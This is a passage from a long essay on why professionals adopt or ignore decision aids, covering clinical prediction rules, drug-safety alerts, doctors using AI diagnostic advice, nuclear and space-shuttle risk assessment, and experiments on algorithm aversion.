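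The doctors had some reason to be unimpressed. The formula's probabilities matched the actual rates of ischaemia well, but the evidence from Pittsburgh that it improved decisions was weak. Among 33 patients admitted to monitored beds, 25% of diagnoses were mistaken with the formula and 39% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one clear improvement was in a subgroup of 16 patients. Even the 30% reduction in New England changed the decision for only about one patient in 16, so a doctor would have had few memorable successes by which to judge the formula.

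Some doctors also worried about the opposite mistake, missing a diagnosis. In a letter headed *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), an emergency physician was uncomfortable that doctors in the New England trial missed 3.3% of diagnoses with the formula and 2.5% without it. In a trial of that size, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.8 percentage points. But a doctor may be criticized for years for sending home someone who was having a heart attack, while an unnecessary night in hospital rarely draws complaints.

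### The Ottawa ankle rules

The best-known success concerns a less frightening problem. Before the Ottawa ankle rules appeared in the early 1990s, emergency departments X-rayed about 95% of people with acute ankle injuries, and fewer than 15% of them had a significant fracture. Syrowatka (2012), in *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians’ Radiography Decisions*, sets out the rule for the ankle itself (a similar one covers the foot). A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray if at least one of these is true:

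- The bone is tender at the back edge or tip of the bump on the outside of the ankle.
- The bone is tender at the same place on the inside.
- The patient could not take four steps, either just after the injury or in the emergency department.

In *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), which covered 2,342 adults, X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital that adopted the rules and rose at a comparison hospital that did not. About 90% of Canadian emergency physicians later said they used the rules frequently.

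In practice, doctors followed the rules less strictly. Syrowatka describes a 2005 survey by Brehaut and colleagues in which most physicians said they based their decisions mainly on the rules, but only a third could pick out the rules' components from a list without adding others. More than half said they considered the patient's age, which adds nothing once the doctor has checked the other items, and 41% considered a recent fracture, which doesn't predict a new one.

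Many doctors apparently followed the rules better than they could recite them, at least in invented cases. In *Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making?*, Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues (2006) sent 20 such cases to 240 Canadian emergency physicians and used the 116 replies to work out how much weight each physician gave to eight findings. The findings in the rules had a detectable influence on 91.6% of respondents, compared with 12.7% for useful findings outside the rules and 5% for useless ones.

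In Ontario, experts gave one-hour sessions on the rules to staff from 63 hospitals, who rated both the sessions and the rules very highly. But at ten of these hospitals, the share of ankle patients sent for X-rays did not fall. It was 73% before the sessions and 78% after, a difference that may be due to chance. The share fell from 75% to 65% at five hospitals that had turned down the sessions because they were already putting the rules into practice.

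The ankle rules are easier to accept than the chest-pain formula for several reasons. They require no arithmetic, and they use an examination that the doctor would do anyway. They recommend an action, whereas the formula gives a probability, say 28%, and leaves the doctor to decide what to do. They save time, since patients who skip the X-ray go home sooner. A missed ankle fracture is also much less serious than a missed heart attack.

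But design cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors elsewhere used the same rules much less. Graham and colleagues reported in 2001 that fewer than a third of American, French and Spanish physicians used them frequently. A comparable rule for children could safely reduce ankle X-rays by 60%, but in 2010 most emergency departments in the United States and Canada still X-rayed 85% to 100% of children with ankle injuries.

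### Drug-safety alerts

Alerts appear automatically, whereas doctors have to look for a worksheet. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, too high a dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning and carry on.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were justified, and they approved between 29.4% and 100% of them. For allergy alerts, reviewers agreed with at least 63% of the decisions to ignore them. For drug interaction alerts, the approved share ranged from 0% to 95%, so it is hard to say whether the average hospital's overrides were sensible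 or reckless. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports the lowest overall override rate, 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. Reviewers approved of only 85 of the 289 overrides they examined. Forty prescribers, who each triggered more than 20 alerts, accounted for almost half the total and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the rest averaged 70%. This fits the idea that frequent warnings wear doctors down, although those 40 may also have treated more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

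False alarms can make ignoring alerts a reasonable habit. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The sample was limited to drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. Still, a doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 13 times out of 14, though each wrong dismissal could hurt a patient. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm linked unjustified overrides to more injuries from drugs.

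### What decision support achieves

In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials of on-screen aids, with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the aids raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the most successful quarter of trials the gain was between 10 and 62 points, but Kwan and colleagues could not identify what reliably set those trials apart.

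Patients' health improved much less. In the 30 trials that reported how many patients reached a goal such as healthy blood pressure, that share rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Recommended care does not always lead to better health, and some of these trials may have been too short to detect a benefit.

Many of the aids may have gone unused. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, estimated that clinicians used such systems 34.2% of the times they could have. If the same was true in Kwan's trials, and an ignored system does nothing, an overall gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of about 17 points when doctors used the aid. This is a rough guess, since the two reviews cover different trials. Kouri and colleagues also found that 388 of 443 otherwise suitable studies did not report how often the system was used, so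 readers can't tell whether an aid that did little in those studies was bad or just unused.

### Why doctors leave aids unused

Extra work is the explanation with the most direct support. Both the abdominal program and the chest-pain formula did well while assistants operated them. After the eight-centre trial, 30% of the doctors who answered a survey said the program took too long when they were busy. Kwan and colleagues found gains 4.4 points larger where doctors could carry out the recommendation from within the aid. But extra work hardly explains why doctors in Pittsburgh ignored a one-minute worksheet for 69 of 71 patients, since five of the six interviewed said time was no problem. They probably didn't find the worksheet useful.

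The Pittsburgh doctors' own explanation was that the formula did not fit some of their patients. They were right to complain about right bundle branch block, but a better formula could fix that defect. In a commentary published with Corey and Merenstein's study, the physician Stephen Gehlbach asked whether a possible error was enough reason to throw out the whole instrument, since every diagnostic test makes errors. These patients were exceptions like Meehl's broken leg. A doctor with the electrocardiogram in hand could have ignored the formula for them and used it for the rest, but the Pittsburgh doctors gave up on it altogether.

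Doctors may also lack evidence that an aid will help. Very few clinical prediction rules have been formally tested for their effect on patients, according to *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006). Without such a test, clinicians cannot know whether using a rule does good or harm, so it is reasonable for them not to use it. Even an accurate formula can make no difference if doctors already make the right decision in most cases or get its result too late.

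Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, complains of the opposite problem, that doctors often adopt rules too early. Many used a rule for children's head injuries before anyone had published a validation study, and Ranson's score for pancreatitis has been around for decades, apparently without any validation. A rule's popularity seems to have little to do with the evidence for it, and doctors don't seem to dislike formulas on principle.

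False alarms are an obvious explanation for why doctors ignore alerts, and the low share of relevant warnings supports it. The evidence that designers can solve the problem is weaker. Kwan found mention of any attempt to avoid tiring doctors with alerts in only 17 of 122 trials, and the gains in those trials were just 1.7 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Systems that made doctors record a reason for ignoring the advice had gains 4.8 points larger, though the 95% range runs from 0.1 to 9.6. If that difference is real, some overrides are careless, because doctors make fewer when they have to explain them.

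Evidence about fear of lawsuits is mixed. Doctors who did not use the ankle rules told Graham and colleagues that litigation and patients' expectations of a thorough investigation were important reasons. Litigation might help explain why American doctors used the rules less than Canadian doctors did, but the rules came from Ottawa, and Canadian doctors had also become familiar with them early in their careers. Gehlbach's commentary describes an earlier study in which almost 80% of skull X-rays went to patients with none of the recognised reasons for one. The young doctors who ordered them cited disagreement with the criteria, pressure from patients or colleagues, or routine, but not malpractice.

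Fear of blame can discourage doctors from using a decision aid even when they face no threat of a lawsuit. Gehlbach pointed out that doctors would much rather admit too many patients than miss one serious illness, and most decision aids recommend doing less. Doctors might more readily accept an aid that recommended more tests.

Gehlbach thought that doctors' pride was the deepest problem. On this view, doctors accept scanners because seeing through bone was never part of their skill, whereas a formula that outperforms their reasoning competes with what they spent years learning. This is plausible but hard to test with a survey, because people seldom admit to wounded pride. However, only four of the 76 doctors who answered the survey after the abdominal pain trial disapproved of the program on principle, and 94% wanted it to be more widely available. Canadian physicians were also willing to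 tell researchers that they relied on the ankle rules, which suggests that following a rule need not be embarrassing once colleagues do it too.

### Doctors with AI advice

Modern AI removes some of these obstacles. It can read an X-ray without anyone filling in a form and discuss an unusual patient in ordinary language. But the trials so far suggest that doctors can get good advice and still gain little from it.

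Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and not for others. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did help them. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

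The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 4 to 1. The AI also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the two estimates were independent, the radiologist should multiply them and get 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 80%. A radiologist can become overconfident when the AI's estimate matches their own and still dismiss it when it differs.

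In a trial described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let some of them use GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians spent 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, which is not a significant difference.

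Junior doctors who used the abdominal pain program came close to matching its accuracy, while Goh's physicians remained far less accurate than the model. The junior doctors started from 45.7% accuracy, so they had good reason to follow the program's advice. They also had a form that made them collect the right facts, whereas a physician with a chatbot has to decide what to ask it.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are much stronger, but better advice may not be enough. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, a language model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% range, −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points. Either gain could be due to chance. The format of the advice made a large difference to accuracy, so some of the disappointing results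 may reflect how developers presented it. The evidence from other specialties is also mixed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) notes that early trials disagreed, even though advanced models now match or beat trained physicians on the specialty's board exams.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued similarly for separate roles in a 2025 editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025). Separating the roles would stop doctors from discounting good advice, but a hospital that sends a case to the AI alone would lose the information that improved the radiologists' accuracy in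 the experiment, because the AI did not have it.

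## Numerical risk estimates in nuclear power and spaceflight, 1960s to 2026

Nuclear engineers had to calculate the chance of a meltdown at an American commercial plant because there had been none to count. They could not check their estimates the way researchers could test a diagnostic program, on hundreds of patients whose illness soon became clear. Regulators distrusted such calculations for decades and then adopted them, although there were still very few accidents to check them against.

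### Safety without probabilities

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It licensed early reactors case by case, largely on its staff's judgment, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), designers had to list events that could credibly start a serious accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, and show that the plant would cope with each one. They could ignore a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible. Engineers called this approach deterministic, although deciding what was credible meant estimating probabilities by judgment.

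The AEC's advisers did try a formula. In the late 1940s its Reactor Safeguards Committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed that nobody should live within a certain distance of a reactor:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons, needed a circle with a 5-mile radius around it. The circles around Hanford's reactors extended past the site's boundary, even though the site was very isolated. The government needed the plutonium, so the committee looked for another solution. It asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

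In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford suggested treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining them. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic answers this way. Its staff could not think of every path to failure, and none of its statisticians or engineers understood both reactors and statistics. The AEC's first major study of accidents at civilian reactors, published in 1957, described alarming consequences but could offer only experts' guesses about how likely they were. Some experts refused to guess, because giving a number would imply that the probability could be known.

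The lack of probability estimates mattered less while engineers believed that the containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor, would hold whatever a meltdown released, so that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach the containment. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it can melt through the concrete floor. Regulators then had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely rather than harmless, and critics could reasonably ask them for a probability.

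### Two pumps

By then engineers had better tools from missile and space programmes. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of that accident.

Engineers use a fault tree to calculate the probability at a branch. They start from the failure of a whole system and work back to the faulty pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, the engineers multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Engineers can therefore use failure records for the parts to estimate how often a system will fail, even if the whole system has never failed.

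Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose an invented plant loses its normal water supply once every ten years and then depends on two backup pumps, either of which can save the core. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the plant melts down about once in 100,000 years.

Now add a probability of 0.001 that a single cause disables both pumps. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that someone has maintained incorrectly. The probability of losing both becomes:

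0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

That is 11 times the first answer, or a meltdown about once in 9,000 years, and the shared cause accounts for 91% of it. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-cause failure. Leaving it out of the calculation also leads to bad decisions about what to fix. A third pump would make the system 100 times safer if failures were independent, but it reduces the probability of failure by only 9% if the shared cause disables all three.

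Good records may not reveal the problem. In 300 tests of the two pumps, the plant's staff should see about six individual failures, enough for a rough estimate of each pump's reliability. But there is a 72% chance that they won't see both pumps fail together in any of those tests.

Critics of probabilistic risk assessment feared that reactor studies left out many possible failures. A reactor has several backups, so its calculated risk is the product of many small probabilities. The smaller that product is, the more easily an omitted failure can outweigh it. In the mid-1960s an AEC contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Eight independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would produce the lower figure, which implies an average wait of about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC did not believe the estimate and attributed the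 error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The contractor had been trying to rescue an update of the 1957 study. The update had found even worse consequences, because reactors had become larger, and the AEC decided not to publish it. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead it. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study," according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

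Sixty people worked on the study over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, examined two plants in detail and gave these estimates for a typical reactor:

| Event | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
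|---|---|
| Core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million |

The operating record was too short to confirm even the first figure. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. If meltdowns happened once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 200. Rasmussen's estimate was about 300 times lower than that rate, so it depended almost entirely on the trees.

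The most useful results showed which kinds of accident mattered most. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances that require a shutdown contributed more to the risk than people had thought. The team also found that meltdowns were more likely than experts had expected, but that most would do much less damage, and that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant.

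Most people read only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It put the yearly chance that any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteor. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after the accident. According to the summary's own tables, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades.

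### The review and the accident

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, which the team had put at a factor of five either way. They blamed poor data, bad statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. They also called the study "inscrutable" because outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end.

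Their best example was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled safety systems that should have been independent. Four valves that were keeping the reactor's pressure down failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. Rasmussen's team had treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank has about a one-in-seven chance of covering 500 on the next.

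Expert judgment also had problems in the study. Rasmussen's team seems to have relied on expert opinion where data on human error were thin. Its estimates of the harm from radiation came from a group with a narrower range of views than the field as a whole, so the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow. A formal method can therefore understate uncertainty when the people who supply its inputs are overconfident.

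In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms. In a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also supported "extended use" of probabilistic risk assessment. Its staff could use the method to rank accidents or compare designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

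Using the method only to compare designs is sensible when the estimates for both share the same error, because much of it cancels out. But an engineer who compared a two-pump design with a three-pump design and forgot about a shared cause of failure would get the comparison badly wrong too.

Newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned the study, and many of its own staff interpreted the decision similarly. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled a "chilling effect", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Two months after the decision, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal pumps failed, and an unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled its backup pumps. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel misled the operators, who shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

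This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had called important. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect that finding. But the study had not predicted the exact sequence. It had analysed a different reactor design and included no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. The accident showed that the trees could direct attention to neglected dangers, but not that they could estimate the probability of those dangers correctly.

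### From "risk-based" to "risk-informed"

Official commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment. The NRC says it also began asking about plants near large cities, and that the industry responded with assessments of Indian Point, Limerick and Zion. In 1986 the NRC published safety goals, which defined in broad terms how much risk to the public was acceptable. Regulators came to use a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

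The invented plant with two pumps shows why critics worried about such a benchmark. An analyst who assumes the pumps fail independently estimates one meltdown in 100,000 years, so the plant passes easily. Including the shared cause raises the estimate to one in about 9,000 years, and the plant narrowly fails. When the NRC drafted its policy on severe accidents in the early 1980s, environmental groups objected to relying too heavily on risk assessment, especially in combination with numerical goals, and the NRC revised the draft in response.

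The NRC set out its main policy on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). It wanted to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed, but as a complement to its deterministic rules and in support of "defense-in-depth", the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC had not revised this statement by 2021, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021).

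Regulators call this approach "risk-informed". Officials consider the risk estimate together with engineering judgment and fixed safety requirements, so a plant with a very low calculated risk must still have its backup systems. In a "risk-based" system, officials would judge a plant only by whether it met the numerical limit.

One reason for this choice is that no tree can be complete, which Lewis and colleagues considered impossible in principle because nobody can prove that they have thought of every accident. A calculated probability covers only the accidents in the tree, but layers of protection can also help against others. Another, practical reason was that hundreds of existing licences and rules rested on deterministic requirements, which, as Bartel explains, the NRC could not quickly replace. A 2012 proposal would have had the NRC formally adopt a broader framework for managing risk,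 but by 2016 the agency had taken no policy action on it.

Other industries have made similar compromises. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found a mix of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five sectors they examined, including aviation and finance. They want AI developers to combine the two as well.

### The space shuttle

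NASA had helped develop the methods that Rasmussen's team used, but it lost confidence in them early. It adopted fault trees in the 1960s and got numbers with very large uncertainties. Bartel notes that NASA began to back away from these methods at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them, which gave opponents of nuclear power a good argument. NASA officials preferred engineering judgment for crewed flights. In a 1985 document on the space shuttle, they described the difference between crewed and uncrewed programmes as one of philosophy, "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment".

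In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

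Risk estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much. NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, who reported to those managers, 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Officials defended the managers' figure, which did not come from a risk model, by arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A safety officer had counted failures in earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. The shuttle had two such rockets, so that rate suggests a failure in about one flight in 12.

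NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 67. The crude count overstated the risk by a factor of less than six, while the managers understated it by a factor of about 1,500. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, which was also a judgment, was the closest of the three. The shuttle is therefore better evidence against letting managers overrule engineers and dismiss past failures than against expert judgment in general.

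NASA also had formal rules, and officials weakened them. One rule allowed an engine part to run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials made 1,375 seconds the limit and called this conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. Two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

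The rubber seals that failed on Challenger had eroded on earlier flights. Officials had a formula for the erosion, but some of the data points it was fitted to were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Feynman wrote of the formula, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after the accident.

### Were the reactor estimates too optimistic?

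Good evidence supports the criticism that WASH-1400 made reactors look too safe. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded, and other critics thought the study's evacuation plans were unrealistic. The reviewers thought the number of cancers could be up to four times as high as the study had estimated, depending on how radiation causes cancer, which biologists still disputed.

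Three Mile Island also seems to count against the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. About 50 US plants were running in 1975, so by early 1979 they had probably accumulated around 400 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. At five times that rate, the upper end of the study's range, it was about 10%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, particularly at a plant with a different design from those studied, but it makes the higher rate more plausible.

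Defenders replied that the study was more likely too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that if the study was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study independently, gave it some support. They thought the study probably gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, still doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

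In 1990 the NRC published a new study of five plants, based on 15 more years of data, and found them somewhat safer than WASH-1400 had suggested. Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group who later directed the NRC's research, has said that Rasmussen's frequencies were "more or less right". Both assessments are encouraging, but neither is independent proof that the estimates were accurate, because a newer model can have the same omissions as an older one.

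The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan shows how much such omissions can matter. After an earthquake, the plant's emergency power came on as planned, but a single tsunami then knocked it out, and three reactors melted down. Multiplying three separate meltdown probabilities would have made that outcome seem practically impossible. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider the method weakest at estimating the overall level of risk and recommend combining it with statistics on real accidents and near-accidents.

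### Why regulators and utilities used them anyway

The nuclear industry adopted risk assessment even though nobody could check the estimates that mattered most, so proven accuracy can't explain why it did. By contrast, doctors in Pittsburgh didn't use a chest-pain formula whose probabilities matched what happened to patients.

Better data made adoption possible but did not guarantee it. The NRC says that engineers lacked usable data and accepted methods until the late 1960s. Every later year of operation added records of failed pumps and valves. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues already thought the method was good enough for wider use, but the NRC's staff still held back from using it more widely.

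Three Mile Island probably mattered more. It changed few of the numbers, but it embarrassed the NRC, which had neglected the study's warning about small leaks. The accident may get slightly too much credit, because the NRC had officially endorsed wider use of risk assessment two months earlier. The change was also neither quick nor complete. In the early 1990s the NRC set up a working group after its advisers found that staff were using the method inconsistently. John Garrick, an early developer of the method, wrote in *PRA-based risk management* that some resistance remained, although much less than before.

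Pressure from the regulator had a more direct effect, since the industry assessed Indian Point, Limerick and Zion to answer the NRC's questions. No one had comparable power over doctors who ignored a worksheet. Utilities also had their own reasons to do assessments, which could show which repairs would do most for safety and keep a plant running. Saul Levine, who managed the WASH-1400 team, had used the study to argue that some rules were too strict and others too weak. In 1998 the NRC issued guidance on using risk assessments to support licence changes, which utilities could request in order to run their plants differently.

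## Experiments on why people reject a rule that outperforms them, 2015 to 2026

The Pittsburgh doctors who gave up on the chest-pain formula had several possible reasons, and it is hard to tell from interviews which mattered most. Experiments can separate such reasons by changing one thing at a time. Many recent experiments build on Hillel Einhorn's 1986 argument that people have to accept error to make less error. Einhorn had earlier studied the pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's disease.

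Einhorn drew on experiments in which people guess a random sequence. Suppose a light flashes red 70% of the time and green 30%. Someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time but gets every green flash wrong. People tend to look for a pattern instead and guess red about as often as it comes up, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Einhorn thought that clinicians look for the cause of each outcome, which encourages them to hope they can get every case right, whereas a statistician accepts in advance that some predictions will be wrong. On this view, people reject a formula because they know it will make mistakes and believe a human might not.

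### Watching a model make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In three of them, participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts.

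Some participants began with 15 practice cases. After each one they saw the right answer, along with their own forecast, the model's forecast or both. Others had no practice. In the main version, everyone then chose whether a human or the model would make all of their next ten forecasts, which paid $1 each if they came within 5 percentiles of the truth. In the other two studies, which took place online, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. These studies used ten practice cases and one forecast that paid up to $1.

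The models outperformed participants in every study, but the student model was not very accurate. In the first study, its forecasts that could earn money missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for participants. It would have earned an average of $1.78, meaning fewer than two of its ten forecasts were close enough to win. The airline model had a much larger advantage, missing by 4.3 ranks in the bigger airline study, compared with 8.3 for participants.

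That study had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its data, gives the number who bet on the model:

| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No practice | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had, so seeing the forecasts changed the choice of about one person in seven. Seeing their own larger mistakes had no clear effect on people's choices. Of the 255 people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's, about 230 had seen the model outperform them, but most of the 255 still bet on themselves.

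People had good reason to think less of the model after seeing it work. Those without practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, while people actually got about two. Practice roughly halved both expectations but reduced support only for the model.

These results don't fit Einhorn's explanation very well. In every group, people thought the model was more likely than a human to get a forecast exactly right. Even among those who thought this, seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people learn more from a model's small mistakes than from a human's larger ones. Participants also believed that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would make a human's errors seem more temporary.

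In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so loyalty to their own forecasts can't fully explain the aversion. But more people chose the model over a stranger than over themselves. Aversion may therefore be strongest among people the model would replace, although this comparison comes from two separate experiments.

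### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, whether people would accept a model if they could alter its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had done on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use all of its forecasts unchanged or none of them, 32% chose to use the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

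A later experiment with 816 people tested how much freedom they needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

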